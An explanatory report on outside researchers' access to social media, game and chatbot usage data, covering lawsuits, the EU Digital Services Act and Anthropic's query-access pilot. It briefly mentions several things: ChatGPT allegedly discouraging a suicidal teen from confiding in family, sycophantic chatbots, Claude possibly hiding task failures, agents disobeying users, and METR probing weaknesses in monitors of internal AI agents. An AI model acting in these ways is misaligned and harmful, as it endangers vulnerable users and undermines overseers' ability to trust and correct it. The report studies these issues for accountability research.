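A public interface, or API, lets researchers' software request records without a special agreement. Twitter's was free for academics. Meta offered CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how posts from public pages and accounts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter withdrew free access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle the following year. Meta replaced it with a library that fewer people could use, and X, as Twitter is now called,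 began charging high fees.

Neither company needed anyone's agreement to do this. A researcher halfway through a five-year study of Twitter had to pay, find another source or stop. Much of the research on games also depends on companies' goodwill. Earlier studies used League of Legends matches and Steam playing times from interfaces that Riot Games and Valve could close.

Boutopoulou gives the example of Meta, which has agreed, subject to court approval, to limit teenagers' time on its services by default and restrict their use late at night. Outsiders would need Meta's data to find out whether these limits work. Boutopoulou has a stake in the argument because she is the lead author of a report for a British taskforce on access to social media data. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the taskforce spent a year gathering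 evidence and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers.

### Donated and purchased chats

In data donation, researchers get data from a company's users rather than from the company. Users can download their chat histories and share them, or install a browser extension that records what they see, as participants did in the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues.

Studies that ask people to donate their data lose participants with each extra step. *Beyond Red Teaming*, a 2023 article from NYU's Center for Social Media & Politics, reports that people are more willing to give researchers a Twitter username than to install an extension or download their YouTube history. Extensions are also expensive to build and record almost nothing from phones. Companies may threaten to sue, as Facebook did when other NYU researchers used an extension to study its advertising. The center therefore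 wants AI companies to make it easy for users to donate their data.

It also argues that donated chats raise fewer privacy problems than donated social media feeds, because OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their prompts and the answers. Those terms don't protect the sister in the earlier example, whose drinking problem appears in a conversation she doesn't own.

The main limit of donation is still that volunteers differ from people who don't volunteer, and an easy donation button wouldn't fix that. A reader of the Center for Humane Technology's proposal pointed out that children are another gap.

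Researchers can also pay a panel of volunteers for their records, as Rutgers University did, or buy or license data from companies. Aiso, which helps brands appear in AI answers, owns a database of licensed chats with names and other identifying details removed. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used 317 of Aiso's records to look for signs that chatbots had persuaded people to buy things or talked them out of it.

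After removing a duplicate, only 67 of the conversations involved someone looking for something to buy. The chatbot suggested products or places to buy them in 52. The user wrote again about the same purchase in 18, and nobody reported buying anything or giving up. By contrast, in a July 2026 American survey that Tannenbaum cites, 57.5 percent of people who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it.

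Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, acknowledges that the data can't establish how often chatbots persuade people. Aiso had selected the conversations for their business interest, and about three-quarters of the 67 concerned accommodation, travel or leisure. Any commercial dataset will similarly reflect how the seller selected the data.

A buyer should also find out where the chats came from. Bekos and colleagues, whose study of trackers is described below, cite a report on malicious browser extensions that copied people's conversations from ten AI services without their consent.

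### What comes out in court

Lawsuits can reveal records that a company would never have published. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death by suicide that April, at age 16. Their filings quote from months of his conversations with ChatGPT.

According to the Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, the filings show that Raine began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and gradually came to confide in it. They also show that the chatbot mentioned suicide six times as often as he did, discouraged him from talking to his family, and kept the conversation going as the warning signs became clearer.

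OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that the family had quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't compare the two accounts. The public filings show how a person's relationship with a chatbot can change over months, which separate conversations can't show. But they cover only one family's case, in excerpts chosen by the opposing sides, so they can't establish how often this happens.

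The largest disclosure came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and later sought users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to do so until late September.

The Times wanted 120 million chats from OpenAI but accepted its offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and provide only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 percent had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to provide the whole sample with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

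The lawyers and experts in the lawsuit receive about 15 times as many conversations as OpenAI used in its own replay study, but they can use them only for the lawsuit. A psychiatrist who wanted to search the same chats for delusions would have no right to see them. Nobody asked the users about having their chats used for the lawsuit or for that kind of research.

### What game clips are worth

Investors are paying a great deal for companies that control data, while academics struggle to get it for free. In late 2024, OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal, a clip-sharing service, to get its data for training. The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* attributes the figure to The Information. Medal's founder, Pim de Witte, turned down the offer and in October 2025 launched General Intuition, a sister company that trains AI on the clips.

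The clips are valuable because they show the game from the player's point of view, and Medal can match many of them to the player's actions. A model can learn from them how people respond to what they see. General Intuition hopes this will carry over to robots and self-driving cars. De Witte points out that players crash far more often in driving games than people do on real roads, so the clips contain many dangerous events that are rare in real driving.

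In September 2026, General Intuition raised $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, up from $2.3 billion earlier that year. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the company had raised more than $650 million in total and that Medal was on track to receive three billion clips a year. Medal's audience was more than 17 million players a month, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026).

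These figures aren't prices for the data alone. OpenAI's offer was for a whole company with staff and users, and General Intuition's investors are also backing its researchers and models. Still, both businesses depend on records that competitors can't get.

Data holders have a strong reason not to hand out copies, since a university might leak or publish the data, or a student who worked with it might join a rival. Ten years ago, a game publisher could give old recordings to a university without losing much. Now its lawyers would probably ask what an AI company might pay for them.

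No study has measured whether rising prices have made companies less willing to share, but the existing agreements are consistent with that. Nintendo and Microsoft gave Open Play data on when people played, which would be nearly useless for training a model to play games. Microsoft used its detailed recordings of Bleeding Edge to build Muse.

A company could let academics analyze commercially valuable clips in a secure room, because research on how players cooperate wouldn't make the clips less useful for training robots. But the company would have to pay for staff and computing, and might worry about what the researchers would find.

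### Who gets the data from Chatbot Arena

AI companies don't have equal access to user data either. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A company that runs its own model receives the requests sent to that model, so companies whose models are picked more often learn more about what visitors ask.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of this data, OpenAI 20.4 percent, and 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7 percent. The site showed the big companies' models more often and removed fewer of them. It also let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score; Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

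To test whether the data was useful, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

The site's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. They also disputed how the paper had counted open models. On the training experiment, they objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI, with no human votes.

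The last objection is a good one. ArenaHard's questions come from the Arena, so training on similar questions should raise a model's score, and the result doesn't show that the model became better for people in general. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But the reply doesn't change the basic imbalance, which is that volunteers supplied the requests and votes for free and two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

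### What chatbot sites send to trackers

Some of what people type also reaches companies they may not know are involved. Many websites contain trackers, small pieces of other companies' software that measure visits or help target advertising. Trackers often collect the page's title and address, and on a chatbot site the title may summarize what the user just asked.

For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened accounts on 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded where each site sent information. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and 15 sent the conversation's address or identifying code. The recipient can use that code to connect later information to the same chat, though the code doesn't reveal what the chat was about.

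Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from both the user and the chatbot to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. Only Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. Google and Meta are advertising companies themselves, so chats with Gemini and Meta AI still go to an advertising company. Private chat modes, where available, greatly reduced the tracking.

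*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) reports a larger test, run in May 2026, of 42 services, including 17 for health, law or education. The researchers held several conversations on each service, since some create a title only after the first message. They found that 21 services sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that sent titles or exact words, 11 also sent trackers the user's email address, which could link the conversation to a named person.

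The researchers used free accounts and accepted every request to allow cookies, so more careful users may leak less. Bekos and colleagues think much of this leakage is accidental, because the trackers work the same way on chatbot sites as they do everywhere else. The tests also don't show what the recipients did with the information. Trackers typically get only fragments, and a researcher studying someone's change of mood would need much more than a list of titles. Even so, an advertising company can receive the subject of someone's health question without applying to anyone, while a university researcher may spend months applying for the same information.

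### The European right of access

The European Union has created a legal right to some of this data. Its Digital Services Act, or DSA, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 of the law gives researchers two ways in:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Public posts and their like counts | What each user saw and clicked |
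| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at nonprofits | The same, if affiliated with a research organization and vetted by a regulator |
| Who handles the application | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

In both cases, the research must concern what the law calls systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or mental well-being. Applicants must disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure, according to the European Commission (2025).

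As written, the rules give researchers broad access to internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of what they can request, including individual users' histories, the data behind personalized recommendations, and the results of tests of new features. This would give outsiders some of the data employees have, though they still couldn't run their own tests. Companies have to publish catalogs of their data, but researchers can request data that isn't listed. A company can't refuse just because the data is commercially valuable, although the regulator may then require tighter security, such as having researchers work in a secure room.

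In practice the process has been slow. Before it opened, the regulator in Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their EU base, surveyed researchers about their plans. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them within six months. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications after nearly seven months. A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) confirmed that nobody had yet obtained access.

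In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer applied on 28 October 2025, the day the system opened, and got an answer on 19 February 2026. The application failed five of seven requirements, including data security and the reasons for wanting that particular data.

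Goanta and Iamnitchi had also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which made the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was only advisory, so Irish law applied. They mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and think such sensitive data deserves strict safeguards. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, though a small university may have few available.

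By mid-September 2026, regulators still hadn't approved any application for access, according to a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) had reported earlier that month that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes making a request, so Weller's account is probably right.

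Public data is easier to get, but approval rates vary by platform. In notes on another talk, Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The EU can punish companies that obstruct researchers, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) discusses the case, which was partly about data access. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X had delayed reviews, set tight limits on data and blocked researchers from collecting public posts automatically. The decision also bars platforms from using high prices to keep researchers out, a protection academics lacked when Twitter ended free access.

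### Does the law reach chatbots and games?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and the game platform Roblox to the list of services with extra duties under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The list has 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The three new ones have until January 2027 to comply.

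The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, only part of its audience there. It is unsettled whether the law also covers chats in which the model answers without searching. When the Commission designated Snapchat, it included the social network but left out private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the risks of the chat function anyway, because it is a system related to search.

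If only search counts, outside alignment researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not the long conversations in which people became deluded. If chats count too, a vetted researcher could investigate how often such conversations happen and how many people have them, which Moore and colleagues couldn't determine from 19 volunteers. The right to public data adds little, because hardly anything on ChatGPT is public except conversations people have shared by link.

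The law fits Roblox better, since its users make games for one another and talk while they play. A researcher could request records to study how strangers approach children there. Most other games remain out of reach because the law's extra duties apply only to search engines and to services that spread users' own content to the public. A game like PowerWash Simulator wouldn't qualify no matter how many people played it.

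The requirement to study a systemic risk also excludes much of what alignment researchers want to know. Research on chatbots that encourage self-harm would clearly qualify, but a project on whether players' choices reveal what they value probably wouldn't, unless the researchers could connect it to one of the listed risks.

A separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google to share anonymized search data with other search engines. Google notes that the Commission adopted more detailed requirements in July 2026 on who is eligible, what Google must provide and how often. So regulators can compel a company to share valuable behavioral data regularly, though in this case they did so to help its competitors.

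## What happened when an AI company let outsiders study its logs?

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research teams study its logs of conversations with Claude. The teams were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They wrote their own questions, and Anthropic ran them through a tool that uses Claude to read the logs. The teams received counts and short descriptions but never saw a conversation. This kind of arrangement is called query access.

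Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. In an earlier project described by the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's staff analyzed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, while MIT's researchers ran a separate trial. Anthropic's claim is fair if running a study means choosing the research questions, though Anthropic's staff still operated the tool.

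### How Anthropic Insights works

The tool is called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) first described it, under the name Clio. A researcher gives it a list of questions to answer about every conversation in a sample. Some questions have fixed answers, such as a rating from 1 to 6, which the tool counts. Others are open-ended and need more work.

For example, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford study, wanted to know what high-stakes tasks people bring to Claude. Their question went through six steps:

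1. Claude read 249,834 conversations and decided whether each involved a task that was irreversible or had major public, financial or legal impact. It answered yes for 19,447 of them, or 7.8 percent.
2. For each of those, Claude described the task in one sentence, with instructions to leave out private information.
3. The tool turned each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar numbers. It then sorted them into groups with k-means, a method that repeatedly assigns each sentence to the nearest group and recalculates where the center of each group lies.
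4. It dropped groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, or merged them with others. *Clio* doesn't give the minimum, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, uses 50 chats as an example.
5. Claude read samples from each remaining group and wrote a name and description. The Stanford team had asked for names in the form of commands, such as "Submit a regulatory compliance filing."
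6. Claude checked the descriptions for private information and removed any group that failed.

The result was 61 groups under 11 broader headings, with the size of each group and tables showing how the groups overlapped with the answers to other questions. If someone had asked Claude to check a lease before signing it, their conversation might have been summarized as "review a rental contract" and then counted in one of the groups.

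Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94 percent of them correctly. An example run of 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. But they found it hard to apply differential privacy to written descriptions, so the tool has no mathematical privacy guarantee. It relies on several imperfect filters, each of which may catch what the others miss.

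Anthropic built it partly for safety work, and staff have used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. This pattern may not be visible in any single conversation.

### From proposal to published data

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the partnerships began in February 2026. Each team proposed a study, and Anthropic's staff helped the team phrase its questions so the tool could handle them. The teams tried their questions on WildChat, revised them again and passed a legal and privacy review. Anthropic then ran the questions on Claude's logs.

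Each team got its own random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The samples covered free and paid consumer accounts but no business customers. METR's sample came from Claude Code and included only conversations from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. It also spanned the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare use before and after.

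Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it, and altered or removed some:

| Team | Subject | Groups altered or removed | Conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | How much time Claude Code saves | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question that Anthropic removed entirely, because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading descriptions.

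Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and withheld only those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards. Shao and colleagues say the company removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which is a broader category. If their description is right, the published data makes Claude's users look better behaved than they were, which matters to anyone using it to study misuse.

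The teams had about 60 days to analyze their results before sharing drafts with Anthropic. In August, the company described the pilot and published the data each team had received, so other researchers can reanalyze it.

### What the Stanford team found

In November 2026, the Stanford team published the only full paper so far. They examined how serious people's tasks were, who led the work and what went wrong.

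Claude sorted the tasks into four levels. It rated 20 percent as ephemeral, such as personal notes, and 24 percent as operational, such as internal documentation. Another 44 percent were consequential, meaning they affected outsiders, were hard to undo or mattered a lot inside an organization. The remaining 12 percent were high-stakes.

Anthropic's summary says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, but these percentages leave out the 34 percent of conversations with no clear task at stake. Counting every conversation brings the figure down to about 37 percent. Several of the paper's other results also apply to only some of the conversations:

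| Finding | Share reported | Which conversations it covers | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was consequential or high-stakes | 56% | Those with a task at stake | About 37% |
| The user led and Claude assisted | 72% | Nearly all | About 71% |
| Claude taught the user something | 67% | Those where the user was trying to learn | About 47% |
| Something slowed the user down | 49.7% | All | 49.7% |
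| The user actively tried to fix the problem | 78.7% | Those where something slowed the user down | About 39% |

The definition of "consequential" that Claude used also covered work more ordinary than the word suggests, such as a carefully worded email to a client.

High-stakes tasks were most common in legal and financial conversations, making up about 24 percent of tasks there. Conversations about high-stakes tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral tasks. Shao and colleagues conclude that people engage more as the stakes rise, but legal questions may take longer to discuss whatever the stakes. The team compared only two answers at a time in its tables, so it couldn't check whether high-stakes conversations were longer than others on the same subject.

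The share of people who used Claude's answer unchanged also fell, from 21 percent for ephemeral tasks to 13 percent for high-stakes ones. Between consequential and high-stakes tasks, however, the share who substantially reworked the answer fell from 60 to 52 percent, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11 to 21 percent. Shao and colleagues take this in one part of the paper as a sign that people examine high-stakes answers most closely, but warn in another that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Reading a few dozen of these conversations might show which interpretation is right, but the team had no access to them.

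The team counted anything that slowed users down as friction, including vague requests and false information from Claude. The most common source, in 42 percent of these conversations, was mistakes by both the user and Claude, as when the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the outcome was productive 81.5 percent of the time, while rephrasing the request worked less well.

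Anthropic goes further in its summary and says that working through friction leads to better results. The study can't show that, because it counted friction as "productive" when Claude judged that it had led to clarification, refinement or learning. Nobody measured whether the finished contract or computer program was better than it would have been without the friction.

### Early results from Oxford and METR

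The other two teams have only preliminary results. In early December, Anthropic's page still listed both write-ups as unfinished, and METR's research page didn't list one.

The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to be more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Users' absorption, frustration and enjoyment also formed patterns similar to those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing.

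These results don't show that Claude's behavior caused the feelings, since a cheerful user may lead Claude to respond more warmly. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, so a friendly tone on one side could have influenced its rating of the other.

METR turned to logs partly because it was having trouble recruiting developers for its experiments. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that more and more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If AI helps those developers most, a trial without them will underestimate its benefits.

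The log study instead compares two times, using a ratio that METR had tried on its own staff's records in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026):

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

If Claude estimates that a task would have taken three hours without AI and the user finished it in one, the factor is 3. The early results suggest that newer models save more time than older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with the known times from an earlier study of developers and found them correlated.

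That is reassuring about which tasks take longer, but less so about the size of the savings. If Claude's estimates were all exactly double the true times, they would still correlate perfectly with them, but the factor would be twice as large as it should be. People also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, so some of the hours "saved" are hours they would never have worked. The earlier staff study in METR's *Notes* describes its estimate as an upper bound in its title.

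METR has since tried another approach in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly assigned people to a newer or an older Claude model and gave them all the same task. Nobody had to work without AI, but the pilot measured only the difference between the two models.

### Why the answers are hard to check

Claude's answers can depend heavily on how a question is worded, and a badly worded question can lead it to put conversations in the wrong categories. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks to address this, but the partners couldn't because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

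They therefore tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. But people use WildChat differently from Claude, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude data.

The Stanford team's test was also small. For each question, the researchers labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels agreed 56 percent of the time at first. The researchers then rewrote the questions until Claude's labels matched theirs on every conversation in the sample.

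That shows they fixed the disagreements they had seen, but it is weak evidence that Claude would label new conversations accurately. Even on ten conversations it had never been tuned on, a version of Claude that mislabels a quarter of conversations would have about a 6 percent chance of labeling all ten correctly.

The team next measured how evenly Claude spread its answers across the available categories for 10,000 WildChat conversations. A score of 0 means every conversation got the same label, and a score of 1 means all the labels were equally common. The question about a task's seriousness scored 0.75. This test can expose a question that always gets the same answer, but it can't show whether the answers are correct, because labels chosen at random would also score close to 1.

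Anthropic's guidance for researchers also warns about questions that must be answered for every conversation. It gives the example of a question about the user's attitude to running. If a user has only asked for book recommendations, Claude may conclude that they prefer to sit still and so dislike running.

The same mistake can happen with questions about harm. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, they will get a complaint about every one, however well it went. Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option or first screening out conversations the question doesn't apply to. The Stanford team did both in its questions about stakes.

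The group descriptions can also make minor problems sound serious. The tool prompts Claude to slightly prefer descriptions that make harmful behavior clear, so ordinary legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy." This preference helps a safety team find problems to investigate, but it makes the descriptions a poor way to count them. Anthropic advises researchers not to use them to measure how common a harm is.

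The group sizes are also uncertain. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Each conversation can belong to only one group per question, although about 10 percent of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics.

The tool's 94 percent accuracy applies only to topics, so it doesn't settle these doubts. Anthropic acknowledges that the 2024 paper didn't validate questions about an AI's behavior or a user's emotions. Much of the pilot depended on those questions. By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers studied whether Claude weakens people's judgment, they could compare its ratings with a human's.

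### Trying to identify the users

Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked researchers at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to attack it. They had two weeks to identify a user or learn something private from the group descriptions.

The company gave them the data, a description of the harms it wanted to prevent and $1,000 in credits for using Claude, with an offer of more. They could also use public records, social media, news archives and other published chat collections. Anthropic treated four outcomes as harms:

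- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
- learning something sensitive about a small group, such as one congregation
- linking an organization to secret plans or activities

The Imperial team achieved none of these. It did connect one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, because the group's description kept distinctive phrases from the project's text. Many unrelated people used the software, so this didn't identify anyone. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that descriptions could expose a company's private software this way, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases. The higher minimum will also hide more of the rare behavior.

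Outsiders can also sometimes work out counts that the tool has hidden. Suppose Anthropic publishes data on a group of 100 conversations in which 70 percent of users showed low frustration and 29 percent showed medium frustration. The count for high frustration is hidden because it is too small. But the three categories must add up to 100 percent, so one user was highly frustrated.

Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy breach unless it exposes something about an identifiable person. That seems reasonable for frustration, since nobody can tell which of the 100 people was frustrated. It would be riskier if the group were narrow and the hidden category were a suicide attempt.

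The test is good evidence that a competent outsider couldn't easily identify people from this data. But it lasted just two weeks and covered only what Anthropic published, not how it stores the original conversations or how its staff use them.

### How independent were the researchers?

Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted to handle an unfinished program. It paid for the runs, operated the tool, and decided what to release. Its contracts let it review the research on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy.

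The first three could justify withholding something embarrassing, but accuracy could give the company the most influence over what researchers write. Anthropic says it used that power to request corrections to descriptions of how its tool works, and had no say over findings or conclusions. The researchers were free to publish results inconvenient for the company. Shao and colleagues, who had a grant from Stanford, state that their conclusions are their own.

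METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. In May 2026, during the pilot, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of its AI and wrote that it did not "adequately support its conclusion." But METR depends on companies for some of its work. It says on its home page that Anthropic and other AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

Researchers who want a second invitation may avoid questions that might jeopardize it, which would limit a study even if the company censored nothing. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but Anthropic chose the three partners from existing contacts, so the pilot can't show how it would treat a stranger with a hostile question. Anthropic is now inviting other researchers to register their interest, and says the first round was slow and took a lot of staff time.

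Outside comment has been sparse. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a post on the blog of the compliance company Captain Compliance, compares the pilot to a controlled research environment. That comparison is a little generous, because approved researchers in a secure room like the one for pupils' records can look at the detailed data, while Anthropic's partners had to trust Claude's interpretation of the data.

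### What a study of alignment would need

The pilot covered collaboration, feelings and productivity. None of the teams set out to test whether Claude pursues what its users want, although the tool could help answer parts of that question. Anthropic's sample questions include whether Claude pushes back on the user at any point. A team could also ask how often Claude fails at a task and hides it.

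To trust the count, the team would need to know how often Claude's labels are wrong. Let s be the share of real cases that Claude flags, and f the share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake. Then

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Suppose Claude flags 2 percent of conversations as hidden failures and catches 90 percent of the real ones. If it never raises a false alarm, the true rate is about 2.2 percent. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the conversations without hidden failures, the true rate is about 1.1 percent, and if it wrongly flags 2 percent of them, there may be no hidden failures.

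Checking Claude's labels on 2,000 ordinary conversations would distinguish these possibilities, but a person would have to read the conversations. Claude users could volunteer theirs, which would be an imperfect sample but probably a better test than WildChat. Human readers, or a model from another company, would also help with the risk that Claude overlooks its own faults.

Researchers would also need to ask users what they thought afterward. In its project with MIT, OpenAI combined log analysis with user surveys, so a company can survey users without giving outsiders the conversations.

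The pilot wasn't designed to detect alignment problems that develop over months. Each team got one sample from a short period, and Anthropic considers these separate samples part of its protection against re-identification. The company says it would have to reconsider the privacy risks before letting anyone follow the same users over time, which a study of how people become deluded would require.

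An agent's actions matter as much as what it writes. To find out why an agent disobeyed its user, an investigator might need its reasoning, a record of its actions and a chance to rerun the task with small changes. *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a July 2026 post in METR's *Updates*, describes the access outside investigators might need.

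Anthropic has already given METR a different, deeper kind of access. During the spring when the pilot took place, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That work tested the company's own systems, so it didn't require reading the private conversations of millions of customers.

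## Should companies share this data for safety research?

Anthropic's pilot showed that a company can let outsiders query its logs without sharing any conversations. Supporters of wider sharing give several reasons, some stronger than others.

### The case for sharing

The most common argument for sharing is that nobody outside a company can check what it reports about its own users. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, describes a recent dispute. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work that he and Levent Alpöge had done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could have contributed. OpenAI said its own investigation had ruled out any contribution from their recent Codex activity. That may well be true, but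 the two mathematicians have no way to verify it.

The bias can also lead companies to exaggerate incidents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study about detecting AI that escapes human control, found wide agreement that AI companies are interested parties. One practitioner suspected that some stories of AI "going rogue" serve to impress investors.

Companies sometimes publish embarrassing results, as OpenAI did with its failed forecast of calculator hacking, but readers can't tell what a company left out. So the argument for outside checks is sound, but it supports less data sharing than its advocates usually want, because one trusted auditor with full access could confirm a company's figures without anyone else seeing the logs. Query access helps less than an audit, because the company still draws the sample and runs the tool.

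Outsiders also ask questions that companies don't. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories and self-reported age and gender from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55 to 64 percent of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. A developer that saw its chatbot mainly as an office tool would neglect most of what these people use it for. In the pilot, Shao and colleagues drew partly on research about how people work together and ended up with 17 questions, including one on politeness.

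Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that the partners did research the company "would not have thought to design." METR's proposal was an exception, since it resembled a study Anthropic was already doing. That overlap was still useful because it gave outsiders a chance to reach a different answer from similar data.

A third argument is that the public learns about harms late when only the company can see them. In *Grounding AI Policy*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, Nicholas (2024) compares chatbots with TikTok. When TikTok seemed to be contributing to children eating laundry detergent capsules, journalists and researchers could see it happening and health officials could respond. If a chatbot privately recommended something equally dangerous, the public might not find out for a long time.

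Research access wouldn't necessarily be faster, though. OpenAI began correcting the sycophantic GPT-4o two days after finishing the rollout, while Anthropic's pilot took from February to November to produce one full paper. Outside researchers are more likely to help with slow changes that nobody complains about. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which people followed a suggestion from the chatbot quadrupled over the period it studied. People have little reason to complain about accepting an offer to draft a packing list, but the increase matters for research on whether people or chatbots direct their conversations.

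Some supporters add that the data should serve users because users produced it. This is the weakest argument for letting companies share it. The people in the logs would bear the risk of exposure, while everyone would benefit, including people who have never used a chatbot. Participants in the survey of ChatGPT users about privacy norms judged safety research no more favorably than advertising. The argument is a better reason to give people control of their own records, so they can choose whether to help researchers.

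### The case against sharing

Privacy is the most serious objection, and it applies mainly to raw logs. Besides embarrassment, Nicholas describes the risk that people will stop asking for help they need if they expect strangers to read their chats. Nicholas also says that researchers who receive users' images could end up holding child sexual abuse material, which would expose them to serious legal trouble.

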